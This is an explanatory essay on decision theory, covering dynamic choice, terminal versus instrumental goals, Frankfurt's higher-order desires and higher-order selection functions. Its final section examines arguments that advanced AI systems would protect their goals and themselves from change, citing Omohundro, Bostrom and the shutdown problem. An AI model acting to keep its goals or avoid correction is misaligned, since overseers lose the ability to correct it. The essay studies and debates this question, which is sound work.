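# Reasoning About One's Own Goals and Relying on One's Future Decisions

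## What are goals, plans and later decisions?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the simplest problems, the agent chooses once and the consequences follow, but most things worth doing take longer. Enrolling for a degree, for example, makes sense only if the student goes on to study for years, and none of that studying can be done on the day of enrolment.

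Philosophers, economists and psychologists study such cases under the name of dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves the agent badly even though each choice in it seems sound. One of its examples, from the philosopher John Broome, is based on the biblical story in which God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither is better than the other, and that they are not equally good either. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and, at the foot of it, just as reasonably turn back. But turning back there is worse than never having left home, because by then he has badly damaged his son's trust. It is hard to say which step was the mistake.

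### Goals and expected utility

A terminal goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues to help achieve another goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. The shopper wants the car keys in order to drive, and wants to drive in order to reach the supermarket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The shopper no longer has any reason to drive or carry the keys, but still wants chocolate and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

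Ordinary language blurs the distinction, since people use the same word "want" for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. Yudkowsky separates the two with a small formal model. It has a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a probability for each outcome given each action, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

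EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3. The agent picks the action with the higher expected utility. In this model, the utilities represent the agent's terminal goals, while its instrumental goals depend on the probabilities. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would stop wanting to give penicillin, even though its utilities had not changed.

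For this to work, outcomes have to be complete. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If curing the sister would also destroy the Earth, that is a separate outcome with its own, very low utility, and it does not show that her life was only a means to something else. The utilities need not be selfish. If an agent cares about strangers, or about whether it has told a lie, its utilities will reflect that.

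The standard justification for assigning one number to each outcome is a theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Completeness requires that the agent can rank any two options, even if only as equal. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires, roughly, that adding the same chance of some third thing to two options does not change how the agent ranks them. Continuity rules out, roughly, an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Gustafsson defends the first three with money-pump arguments, which show that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Not everyone accepts the conditions,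 and Abraham, as Broome describes him, violates completeness. But most of the literature on choice over time starts from expected utility, and it gives a clear enough baseline.

### Plans, policies and agent-moments

Decision theorists draw a sequence of choices as a tree. Each point where the agent has to choose is a decision point, and the branches leaving it are the options. A plan specifies a choice for each decision point the agent expects to reach.

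A policy is more demanding. It is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make, including those that it thinks unlikely. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define it as a function from the history so far, meaning all past actions and observations, to the next action. Policies multiply quickly. Take an agent that acts twice, with two actions available each time and one of two possible observations in between. It faces one empty history at the start and four possible histories at the second step, so there are 2 to the power 5, or 32, policies. (Many of them differ only in what the agent would do after a first action that it never takes. Ignoring those differences leaves eight.)

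An agent can choose one action at a time, or it can choose a whole policy at the outset and then look up each action in it. The two methods often give the same results. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses cases where they differ. In those cases, choosing a whole policy leads to updateless choice, which is doing what one would have wanted to commit to before learning what one now knows.

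An agent-moment is the agent at one decision point, considered apart from its earlier and later selves. The agent-moment that draws up a plan carries out only the first step and leaves the rest to later agent-moments. These are the same person or program, and they usually want the same things, but not always. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island. *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the view that he has to play against his own future self.

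### A project in two steps

Suppose an agent can start a project by giving up 2 units of utility. If it starts, it later chooses whether to finish the project by giving up 3 more units or to quit. A finished project yields 10 units, and an unfinished one yields none.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start, then finish | 10 − 2 − 3 | 5 |
| Start, then quit | −2 | −2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

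The usual way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which predicts what the agent would choose at the last decision and uses that prediction to evaluate the decision before it. At the second point, finishing leads to 5 and quitting to −2, so the agent would finish. The agent should therefore start, since starting leads to 5 and declining to 0.

The 2 that the agent has already spent does not affect the second decision, because it is gone whether the agent finishes or quits. Counting only what is still to come, finishing brings 10 − 3 = 7 and quitting brings 0. Subtracting the 2 from both totals leaves the difference at 7. Under the general principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, how good an option is at a decision point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from there. Some philosophers reject this principle, but backward induction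 in its usual form needs it.

It also needs the agent to trust itself. Gustafsson distinguishes assuming that an agent that has chosen rationally so far will go on doing so from assuming this of an agent that has just chosen irrationally. He thinks it implausible that reason requires an agent to keep trusting itself after such a lapse. The problem arises even in the little project. Suppose that starting is irrational. Then an agent that has started has already chosen irrationally, and nothing guarantees that it will finish. If it would in fact quit, starting is worth −2, which makes starting irrational, as supposed. But it is equally consistent to suppose that starting is rational and that the agent goes on to finish, gaining 5. So the tree and the payoffs do not quite settle whether the agent should start. To conclude that it should, one must also assume that it would choose well at the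 second point however it got there.

Real agents fall short of that anyway. They lose interest, forget, run out of energy or come to want something else. Let p be the probability that the agent will finish if it starts. Then

EU(start) = 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2

Declining is worth 0, so starting is worthwhile only if 7p − 2 > 0, or p > 2/7 (about 29 percent). Starting is worth −0.6 if p is 0.2, 1.5 if p is 0.5, and 4.3 if p is 0.9. Whether the agent should take the first step therefore depends on what it may assume about the second, even though the project itself is the same in each case.

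The more of the cost that comes at the start, the more confident the agent needs to be that its later self will finish the project. For a starting cost c, a finishing cost f and a yield y, the agent should start if p is greater than c / (y − f). Suppose the project still costs 5 in all, but 4 of that comes at the start and 1 at the end. A finished project is worth the same as before, but the threshold rises from 2/7 to 4/9. If the whole cost comes at the start, the threshold rises to 1/2.

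An agent can treat its later choice as part of the plan it selects now or as something to predict. In the table of plans, finishing is part of what the agent selects, so it takes the row worth 5. In the calculation with p, finishing is an uncertain fact about the future, like the weather. Steele and Stefánsson set out both treatments for Ulysses, and in the second they make his later choice a state of the world with a probability attached. Choosing the best plan on the assumption that one will follow it is called naive choice, and predicting what one will do and adapting to it is called sophisticated choice. A naive agent whose real chance of finishing is 0.1 will start, expecting 5, when starting is worth −1.3. The opposite error is too much self-doubt, which leads an agent that would have finished to give up a gain of 5.

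### Causal and evidential decision theory

The number p is the probability of finishing *given that* the agent starts. Decision theorists agree that the phrase "given that" matters but disagree about how to understand it. Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She mistakenly ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, assigns numbers to the same case. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. If she passes with probability 0.9 when she studies and 0.2 when she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying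 −0.6.

In the exam, studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it. Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, separates these two roles. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take both the closed box and a transparent one that contains £1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, so the act counts as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, Schwarz calculates an expected £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. Causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. The choice cannot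 change what is already in the closed box, and taking both gives £1,000 more whatever is there, so the agent takes both. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave rich, while their opponents reply that people in business class are also richer than people in economy, but buying the more expensive ticket does not make anyone rich. Philosophers have not reached a consensus in more than fifty years.

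Whether an agent starts the project can depend on this dispute. Suppose one agent in five is a finisher, who always finishes what it starts, and the rest are quitters, who never do. Finishers start such projects 80 percent of the time and quitters 20 percent, so half of the agents that start are finishers. Suppose also that agents do not know which kind they are. An agent that reasons evidentially will take its starting as a sign that it is a finisher, put p at 1/2, and value starting at 1.5. An agent that reasons causally will leave p at 1/5, because starting does not turn anyone into a finisher. It will value starting at −0.6 and decline. The two agents have the same goals and information, but only the first puts p above the threshold of 2/7.

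### Two open questions

All of these calculations take the 10 for granted. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), a paper on whether rational agents tend to preserve their goals, calls this means-rationality, which means taking suitable means to the ends one has. The paper contrasts it with ends-rationality, which means choosing one's ends for reasons. So one question is whether an agent can reason about the goal itself or only about how to reach it. The answer affects the second step as well as the first. If the agent reconsiders its goal halfway through and decides that the finished project is worth less than 3 to it, quitting becomes sensible.

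The other question is what the agent may base p on. It might use its own record, as an outsider would. It might infer p from the fact that finishing will by then be worth 7 and quitting 0. Or it might hold that finishing is up to it, so its decision to finish is reason enough to count on finishing.

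## What does it add for an agent to reason about its own goals?

An agent that asks whether it should want its project finished at all may form a higher-order goal, such as to keep caring about the project or to stop caring about it. People use "higher-order" for at least three things here that are easy to confuse. The first is a preference about one's own preferences. The second is the reasoning by which someone adopts a new goal or makes a vague one specific. The third comes from mathematics, where a higher-order function takes another function as its input, and some computer scientists and economists have used such functions to describe goals.

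### Wanting to want

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that many animals have first-order desires and some seem to deliberate, but that only humans seem to want their desires to be different.

Some second-order desires don't matter to how a person acts. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to know what their craving feels like. He wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly lock it away before the craving starts. By contrast, another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls a desire that moves a person all the way to action the person's "will", and he calls the wish that a particular desire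 be one's will a "second-order volition". He calls an agent without second-order volitions a "wanton".

He illustrates this with three drug addicts, all of whom have the same irresistible craving and all of whom give in to it.

| Addict | Attitude to the craving | If the craving began to fade |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Hates it and wants the desire to abstain to win | Would be glad |
| Willing | Is delighted with it | Would try to restore it |
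| Wanton | Has no preference about which desire wins | Would not care either way |

A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive. The wanton addict may plan cleverly to get the drug, and may even have a conflicting desire to abstain, but he never considers which desire he wants to act on. So Frankfurt's distinction between wantons and persons does not depend on whether an agent plans or acts on impulse. An agent that maximises expected utility without a mistake could be either.

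In 1974, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey put the idea in terms of preferences. Someone's preference for smoking over abstaining is a fact about them, and people can have preferences about such facts. A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer being someone who prefers to abstain. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is between two ways of spending the evening and the second is between two states of the smoker's mind.

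Three years later the economist Amartya Sen extended this from single preferences to whole rankings. A person might rank the same outcomes one way by self-interest and another way by sympathy for others, and might choose by a third ranking. Sen suggested that people can also rank these rankings, for example by how moral they are, and that this ranking of rankings may be incomplete. He objected that economists used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and behaviour, and so could not describe conflicts between them.

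### Does a second-order desire have any authority?

The unwilling addict has a craving and a wish that the craving not prevail. Although both are his, Frankfurt thinks the addict can truthfully describe the craving as a force other than his own, because in forming the second-order volition he has identified himself with one desire and withdrawn from the other.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, does not see how a difference of order could achieve this. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and then he would be a wanton at the second order. The same question arises at the third order. Frankfurt had more or less granted the premise in a footnote, where he says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the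 sense that they are preferences.

Frankfurt saw the regress coming. When a person commits himself decisively to a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to work can properly refuse to consider whether he also wants to want to want it. Watson finds this either arbitrary, because the person simply declines to go on, or an admission that commitment is doing the work and the order of the desire is not. A person can also commit himself directly to a course of action, with no detour through desires about desires. (Whether such a commitment gives him a reason to carry it out is a separate matter.)

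*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces how Frankfurt's view changed as he returned to the problem at least twice. In the 1980s he compared commitment to arithmetic. Someone who has added a column of figures can always check the sum, and then check the check, but stopping is not arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a conflict. In 1992 he proposed that a person identifies with a desire by being satisfied with it, where being satisfied is just having no tendency to change one's condition.

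Peeters thinks that the earlier version requires too much and the later one too little. Constantly sorting my desires into those I own and those I disown looks more like obsessive self-control than like being a person, and a jealous impulse is still mine after I disown it. Peeters cites the philosopher David Velleman on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father and, on Velleman's reading, made himself ill by trying to disown the hatred. Rostbøll argues that appealing to satisfaction may stop the regress, but only by describing a free person in nearly the same terms Frankfurt uses for a wanton, who can also be perfectly content.

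The comparison with arithmetic is the best of these replies, but it helps Watson at least as much as Frankfurt. It makes sense to stop checking a sum when the results agree, because there is a right answer and the agreement is evidence that one has found it. If a person can stop questioning a desire for a similar reason, then the reasons in favor of the desire justify him, and it doesn't matter that a second-order desire supports it.

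This is roughly Watson's own position. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any value in doing so, not even value that is outweighed. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that the person would, when calm and not self-deceived, describe as making up a good and defensible life. When people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth taking rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. A person who decides that working is best will also want the desire to work to prevail, so the second-order volition is a by-product of the judgement.

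Watson's account has difficulties too. He admits that some desires colour a person's judgement while they last, and that attitudes drilled into someone in childhood can be mistaken for values, so somebody has to decide which moments are the cool ones. But he seems right that being second-order gives a desire no special standing. *It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on theories of free will like Frankfurt's, points out that an agent can resolve a conflict between orders by revising the second-order volition, and that this may be more rational than changing the first-order desire. For example, a student might love the piano but wish she didn't because her parents think it a waste of time. She might do well to keep her love of the piano and drop the wish. That could never be reasonable if higher-order desires had authority simply because they were higher.

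### Taking up a goal and making it definite

Desires about desires mostly concern goals that the agent already has or can imagine having. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Schmidtz asked how people acquire new goals and whether they can do so for reasons.

According to an old argument, people cannot adopt terminal goals for reasons, because a goal adopted for a reason is adopted for the sake of something else and so is not terminal. Schmidtz answered that people can have the goal of acquiring goals. He called such goals maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery. Suppose a school-leaver wants to find a career to devote herself to. She can achieve this only by coming to care about something, and she settles on medicine. From then on she wants to cure her patients for their own sake, even though she adopted that goal in order to have a career. The argument wrongly assumes that the reason for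 adopting a goal must also be the reason for pursuing it afterwards.

The school-leaver knew what she was looking for, but people often start with an end too vague for them to look for means to it yet. The philosophers Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins drew attention to the deliberation needed to make such an end more specific. Someone who wants a good holiday has to work out what would count as one for him this year before he can compare train times. If he settles on walking in the hills, the walking is what the good holiday will consist of, rather than a means to it. He decides by trying out descriptions of a good holiday and seeing how each fits with the other things he cares about. His aim may change along the way, for instance if he notices that he really wants time away from his colleagues.

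The same thing can happen in the two-step project. The goal "finish the thesis" has a definite value only once the student has some idea of what sort of thesis would be worth having written, and many students work that out while writing it.

### Planning to plan better

An agent can also think a lot about itself without reasoning about its goals in this way. *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the purest case. The essay defines planning as using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, and then taking the actions with good predicted consequences. For nearly any goal, it is useful to make sure that there will be more or better planning directed at that goal.

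An agent can follow this advice by improving its own planning, by getting itself better options, or by creating more planners with the same goal. The essay explains the usual instrumental goals in these terms. Self-preservation keeps an existing planner running, resources give it more effective actions, and learning improves its predictions. Even looking up from a phone on the way out of a building counts, because the person's self a second later will know where the door handle is.

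The essay argues that such an agent would not keep improving itself forever without getting anything done, because improvement is only a means, and a sensible planner takes direct steps towards its goal when they are available. It also argues that useful habits tend to become automatic, so agents often end up pursuing things like money as final goals. If so, an agent can acquire a final goal through instrumental reasoning alone, without deciding to adopt it.

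All of this planning takes the goal as fixed. The agent may study and rebuild its own thinking without ever asking whether the goal is worth having. In Frankfurt's terms, it could be a highly intelligent wanton. The essay even lists protecting the goal from change as a useful step, though whether good planners must keep their goals is disputed. One commenter objected that the advice refers to "your goal" as if that were always well defined, when an agent might contain parts with different goals. The reply was that a planner has a goal by definition. That is fair, but it means the advice can't yet help the man who is still working out what a good holiday would be.

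### Goals as functions of functions

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, propose a more general way to describe a goal than a ranking of outcomes or a utility function. Let X be the set of moves open to the agent and R the set of possible outcomes. A context is a function p from X to R, which gives the outcome of each move. Then they define two kinds of higher-order function:

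Quantifier: (X → R) → sets of outcomes

Selection function: (X → R) → sets of moves

Given a context, a quantifier returns the outcomes that the agent considers good, and a selection function returns the moves that the agent considers good.

Maximising is the familiar example. Suppose a traveller can take a morning, noon or evening flight, worth 3, 5 and 5 to her respectively. The quantifier max returns the best value available, so max(p) = {5}. The selection function argmax returns the moves that achieve that value, so argmax(p) = {noon, evening}.

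But an agent might use some other rule. Hedges and colleagues discuss a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine, and an agent who picks whatever comes closest to the average. In their most interesting example, three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority vote, and one judge does not care who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. The judge's moves and the outcomes are the same set, {A, B}, and a good vote is a fixed point of the context p, a vote x with p(x) = x.

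| The other two votes | Winner if he votes A | Winner if he votes B | Good votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A or B |
| A and A | A | A | A only |
| B and B | B | B | B only |

No ranking of the winners produces the last column. When the other two judges have both voted for A, A wins however he votes. His two possible votes are therefore equally good under any ranking of the winners, but only a vote for A gives him what he wants.

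In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) call a selection function closed if, whenever it counts a move as good, it also counts every other move with the same outcome as good. Argmax is closed, but the fixed-point function, which describes this voter's goal, is not. Translating his goal into outcomes and back therefore loses information. His only good vote is A, and its outcome is that A wins. But both of his possible votes have that outcome, so translating back counts both as good.

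Sometimes there is no fixed point. For example, if the contestant with fewer votes wins and the other two judges have split, whichever contestant the third judge votes for will lose. In such cases, Hedges and colleagues let the function return every move, assuming that the judge is equally unhappy with all of them.

The difference matters more when all three judges want to have voted for the winner. An equilibrium is a set of votes that no judge has a motive to change on his own. If one checks only whether each judge is happy with the winner, all eight possible sets of votes qualify, including those in which one judge has voted for the loser. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, instead check whether each judge is happy with his own vote. Then only the two unanimous sets of votes qualify, as one would expect of people who all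 want to be on the winning side.

The judge's goal in this example is about how his vote relates to the result, not about his own goals, so he could still be a wanton. The goal counts as higher-order only because the function that describes it takes a function as its input. But the example shows that a ranking of final outcomes can leave out how an agent's choice relates to the result. We can include this relation by describing each outcome as the judge's vote together with the winner, and assigning utility 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. An ordinary maximiser with this utility function will vote as the last column of the table requires.

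Hedges and colleagues accept that this works but have reservations. Changing what counts as an outcome changes the game for every player. If the analyst keeps the old outcomes and assigns payoffs by hand, she has to solve the judge's problem first, and do so again for each new game. The extra work seems modest in this case, since one rule, "my vote matches the winner", covers every row. One can use the same method on nearly anything.

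### Can means-rationality do all of this?

David Hume held that reason discovers what is true and how to get what one wants, but does not supply the wants. In Watson's decision-theoretic version of this view, reason takes the utilities as given and computes probabilities and expected utilities. On the view Watson attributes to Plato, the rational part of the soul itself judges what is valuable and can move a person to act.

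A Humean can agree that people reason about their goals and still deny that this requires anything beyond means-rationality. Goals are part of the world, so the description of an outcome can include the agent's own future goals, much as it included the judge's vote. The agent then chooses a goal as it would choose anything else, by asking which goals it would be best to have according to the goals it has now.

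This works very well for the addicts. Suppose that for the unwilling addict a life without the craving is worth 10, and a life with the craving (and therefore the drug) is worth 2. A treatment costs 3 and works half the time:

EU(treatment) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 3 = 3

That is better than 2, so he should take it and be willing to give up as much as 4 for it. The willing addict has the opposite values. Treatment is again worth 3 to him, but he already has 10, so he will refuse it. The wanton has no preference about which desire moves him, so he will give up nothing to have a different will. All three take the drug when it is in front of them, but they behave differently when offered treatment. The objection that a utility function cannot represent the difference between them is therefore wrong.

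The school-leaver's case is not much harder. If having a vocation is worth a lot to her, acquiring one is a good means to something she already wants. The P₂B planner also needs only means-rationality.

The reduction is less successful with people who act against their own judgement. Suppose a smoker thinks it best to abstain, and could abstain, but lights a cigarette anyway. If his utilities represent whatever moves him to act, then smoking had the higher utility, and the conflict with his judgement is left out. If they represent what he values, then he is not maximising utility. The Humean can say that Frankfurt's addicts never had the option of abstaining, because their cravings are irresistible, but this reply does not apply to the smoker, who could have abstained. Describing him seems to require both of the systems Watson distinguishes: a valuational system, which produces the judgement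 about what is best, and a motivational system, which produces the action. Including the smoker's future desires in the outcomes does not reduce one system to the other.

The Humean also has difficulty explaining why people become attached to the particular goals they choose. Suppose the school-leaver thought that medicine and teaching would suit her equally well, and chose medicine more or less at random. Ten years later, someone offers her an equally good life as a teacher, and she could switch without difficulty or expense. If curing patients were just her means to having a vocation, she should be indifferent, but she would probably be horrified. The Humean can assign medicine a higher utility from now on, and this will predict what she does, but it only records that her goals have changed. Her original reason for choosing a vocation explains why she has one, but not why she now cares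 so much about medicine in particular.

A Humean may reply that someone with a vague end just doesn't know exactly what he wants. On this view, the man planning his holiday already has a precise utility function, and he discovers what it is by imagining himself on a beach and noticing that he is bored. That must often be what happens. But sometimes he may not yet have a precise preference to discover, and he settles what he wants by deciding. In decision theory, Hedges and colleagues, following Sen, allow an agent with incomplete preferences to choose any option that it does not rank below another available one. This rule determines which holidays are permissible, but it doesn't help the man make his end more definite.

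A different complaint is that the reduction puts the agent's present goals beyond criticism, because they are the standard for judging all the others. This is less damaging than it sounds. Watson argues that nobody can step back from all their values at once, since a person can reject some values only from the standpoint of others. So on either view, people revise their goals a few at a time. The remaining dispute is whether the judgement that guides the revision is just another want or an answer that can be wrong. The reduction cannot settle this, because a follower of Hume and a follower of Plato could write down the same utility function.

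One can write down a utility function for almost any behaviour if the outcomes may include enough detail. For example, a diner who orders the second most expensive wine can be described as maximising the utility of having the second most expensive wine. Hedges and colleagues quote Sen's remark about people who refuse to do certain things on principle. One can always construct a preference that fits their behaviour, but it is "a devised construction and need not have any intuitive plausibility seen as preference". So all reasoning about goals can be redescribed as choosing means, but this does not tell us very much. The Humean account is informative when the agent already has the further goals it mentions, as the unwilling addict does, but not when the only evidence for those goals is the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

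### Are terminal and instrumental goals the right pieces?

The Humean account assumes that an agent has some terminal goals and derives the rest of its goals from them. Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025), in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, defend a hierarchy of this kind, arguing that people have a limited ability to calculate. Their character Alfons wants to live a long and healthy life and to be close to other people. He has no idea how much longer one salad will make him live, so he adopts simpler goals, such as eating healthily and exercising, to guide his daily choices. This saves him a lot of thought but occasionally goes wrong. When his friends want fast food, he joins them, and when the canteen puts the cake in front of the salad, he chooses the cake. His instrumental goals substitute for a calculation he cannot do, so they can conflict with each other and with the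 goals they serve.

Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, has doubts about the top of the hierarchy. He suggests, in what he admits is still a rough idea, that an agent has a goal-model, which represents how it wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how it thinks the world is. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function has to give a number to every possible state of the world, so it usually relies on simple features, such as how much people consume. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral, by contrast, has a rich idea of how the parts should fit together and can tell which changes would bring the building closer to it. But she may be unable to score a mediocre cathedral, or to say what chance of one flawed design she would accept in exchange for another.

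This would make even the simplest calculation about the two-step project difficult, because the calculation needs a value for an unfinished project. If a cathedral builder cannot say how bad half a cathedral would be, she cannot work out how reliable she must be for starting to be worthwhile, even if she knows how reliable she is.

Ngo thinks people do more than steer towards an ideal. A dancer does this while performing, but first she had to choose a piece to learn, and before that a style and a career. He thinks the criteria for such choices come from identity. People think of themselves as good, or successful, or loved, and they choose goals and plans that fit. This might explain why the doctor refuses to become a teacher, if being a doctor has become part of who she thinks she is. Her goal could then be terminal, in that she does not pursue it as a means to anything else, and still depend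 on her identity.

But it does not explain why anyone should trust their identity. In the comments, a reader asked what makes one identity preferable to another. The answer was that it fits better with the person's earlier identities, which ultimately come from whatever the brain happened to reward. That may well explain how people come to have identities, but it is not a reason to be guided by them, and Watson could ask the same question about an identity that he asked about second-order volitions. Ngo himself observes that people protect their identities partly by avoiding evidence against them.

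One response to Ngo is to classify goals by how they are controlled instead of by their purpose. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and assigns part of itself the task of getting coffee. The coffee machine turns out to be broken, and the agent decides to have tea. The part pursuing coffee then has to stop, instead of sending the agent to a café. Its goal is managed, meaning that another process in the agent can restrict it, revise it or switch it off. A goal is unmanaged to the extent that no other process in the agent can do this. Goals can be more or less managed, and close management tends to make a process worse at its task, because the process is not allowed to consider certain options. The alternative is to rely on parts whose own goals lead them to cooperate.

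Managed goals are often instrumental and unmanaged ones terminal, but not always. A terminal goal can be managed, as when a father who loves climbing for its own sake gives it up while his children are small. A goal that began as a means can also become unmanaged. A man who started saving for retirement may find at eighty that he cannot bring himself to spend any of the money, whatever else he wants. The unwilling addict's craving is unmanaged too, although he sees nothing good in it. An agent deciding whether to start a long project needs to know about goals like these, since a craving it cannot overrule may stop the work halfway.

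## Does choosing good means require an agent to keep its goals?

An agent that loses its goal halfway through a project will usually leave the project unfinished. Protecting goals therefore seems sensible, and several writers on artificial intelligence have predicted that advanced machines would do so whatever their goals. Others reply that an agent that drops a goal makes no mistake in its choice of means. They disagree about when the mistake would happen and about which goals an agent should use to judge its future.

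### The argument for keeping goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He argues that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good instrumental reasons to file one.

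Bostrom argues that an agent with a terminal goal it can achieve only in the future has an instrumental reason now to keep that goal from changing. The agent is more likely to work towards the goal later if it still has it then, and that work will make success more likely. The argument does not apply to instrumental goals, which an agent should drop as soon as they stop being useful, just as the shopper who wanted chocolate lost nothing by ceasing to want the car keys.

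*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a discussion of the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's work, describes a stronger version. If an agent cares only about maximising its utility function, and can foresee that some action would alter that function, it will never take the action. "Never" is too strong, as Bostrom's own list of exceptions shows:

- An agent may need to adopt keeping its promises as a terminal goal, and let others check that it has done so, because otherwise nobody will make deals with it.
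- Others may care what its goals are, and reward or punish it accordingly.
- It may have a higher-order goal, for example to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store and process than it is worth, if the situations it covers hardly ever arise.

In all four cases, the change serves the agent's present goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) states the test explicitly. If a machine that wants only paperclips wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead, it should ask which goal would lead to more paperclips. Normally that is the paperclip goal. But suppose a more powerful machine captures it and orders it to switch. If giving in would lead to more paperclips than refusing, then, given its paperclip goal, it should give in.

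A reason to keep a goal is also weaker than a requirement to keep it. According to Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, almost everyone accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. That condition is easy to meet. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Protecting a goal also means giving up other things. Suppose achieving a goal is worth 10, and an agent will achieve it with probability 0.9 if it protects the goal and 0.2 if it does not. Protection is then worth 7, so an agent that would have to give up something worth 8 to protect the goal should leave it unprotected.

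Most agents also have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to a similar argument, about self-preservation, because something can help with one goal without helping with the agent's goals as a whole. The same is true of keeping a goal. If a woman's ambition to win chess tournaments is ruining her marriage, keeping the ambition will help her win tournaments, but losing it might serve everything else she wants.

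These qualifications don't affect the core of the argument. When keeping a goal has no drawbacks and conflicts with nothing, it still looks like a means to achieving the goal, so a good planner would keep it.

### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that means-rationality requires this. They can accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. Their claim concerns what counts as a failure of means-rationality, and it has five steps:

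1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has.
2. It does not require an agent to take means to goals it does not have.
3. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it can ignore the goal from then on without being means-irrational.
4. Nor did the agent fail to take any required means while it still had the goal.
5. So at no time does the agent fail to take a required means to a goal that it has at that time.

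The first three steps are hard to dispute. A woman who stopped wanting to be a dancer when she was twelve is not irrational for not practising at forty. Whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on the fourth step.

Southan and colleagues' position would be much harder to defend if their opponents could appeal to ends-rationality, which concerns reasons to have one goal and not another. A pacifist may refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he thinks killing is wrong, and a man may protect his love of music because his life would be worse without it. But Bostrom's prediction is meant for agents of almost any kind, including those that have no moral beliefs and no well-being to lose. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future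 pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this preference is irrational, because the man could still be an excellent planner. An argument about agents that are intelligent in this sense has to rely on means-rationality alone. Ends-rationality wouldn't always help Bostrom anyway, since an agent that can choose its ends for reasons may find a good reason to abandon one.

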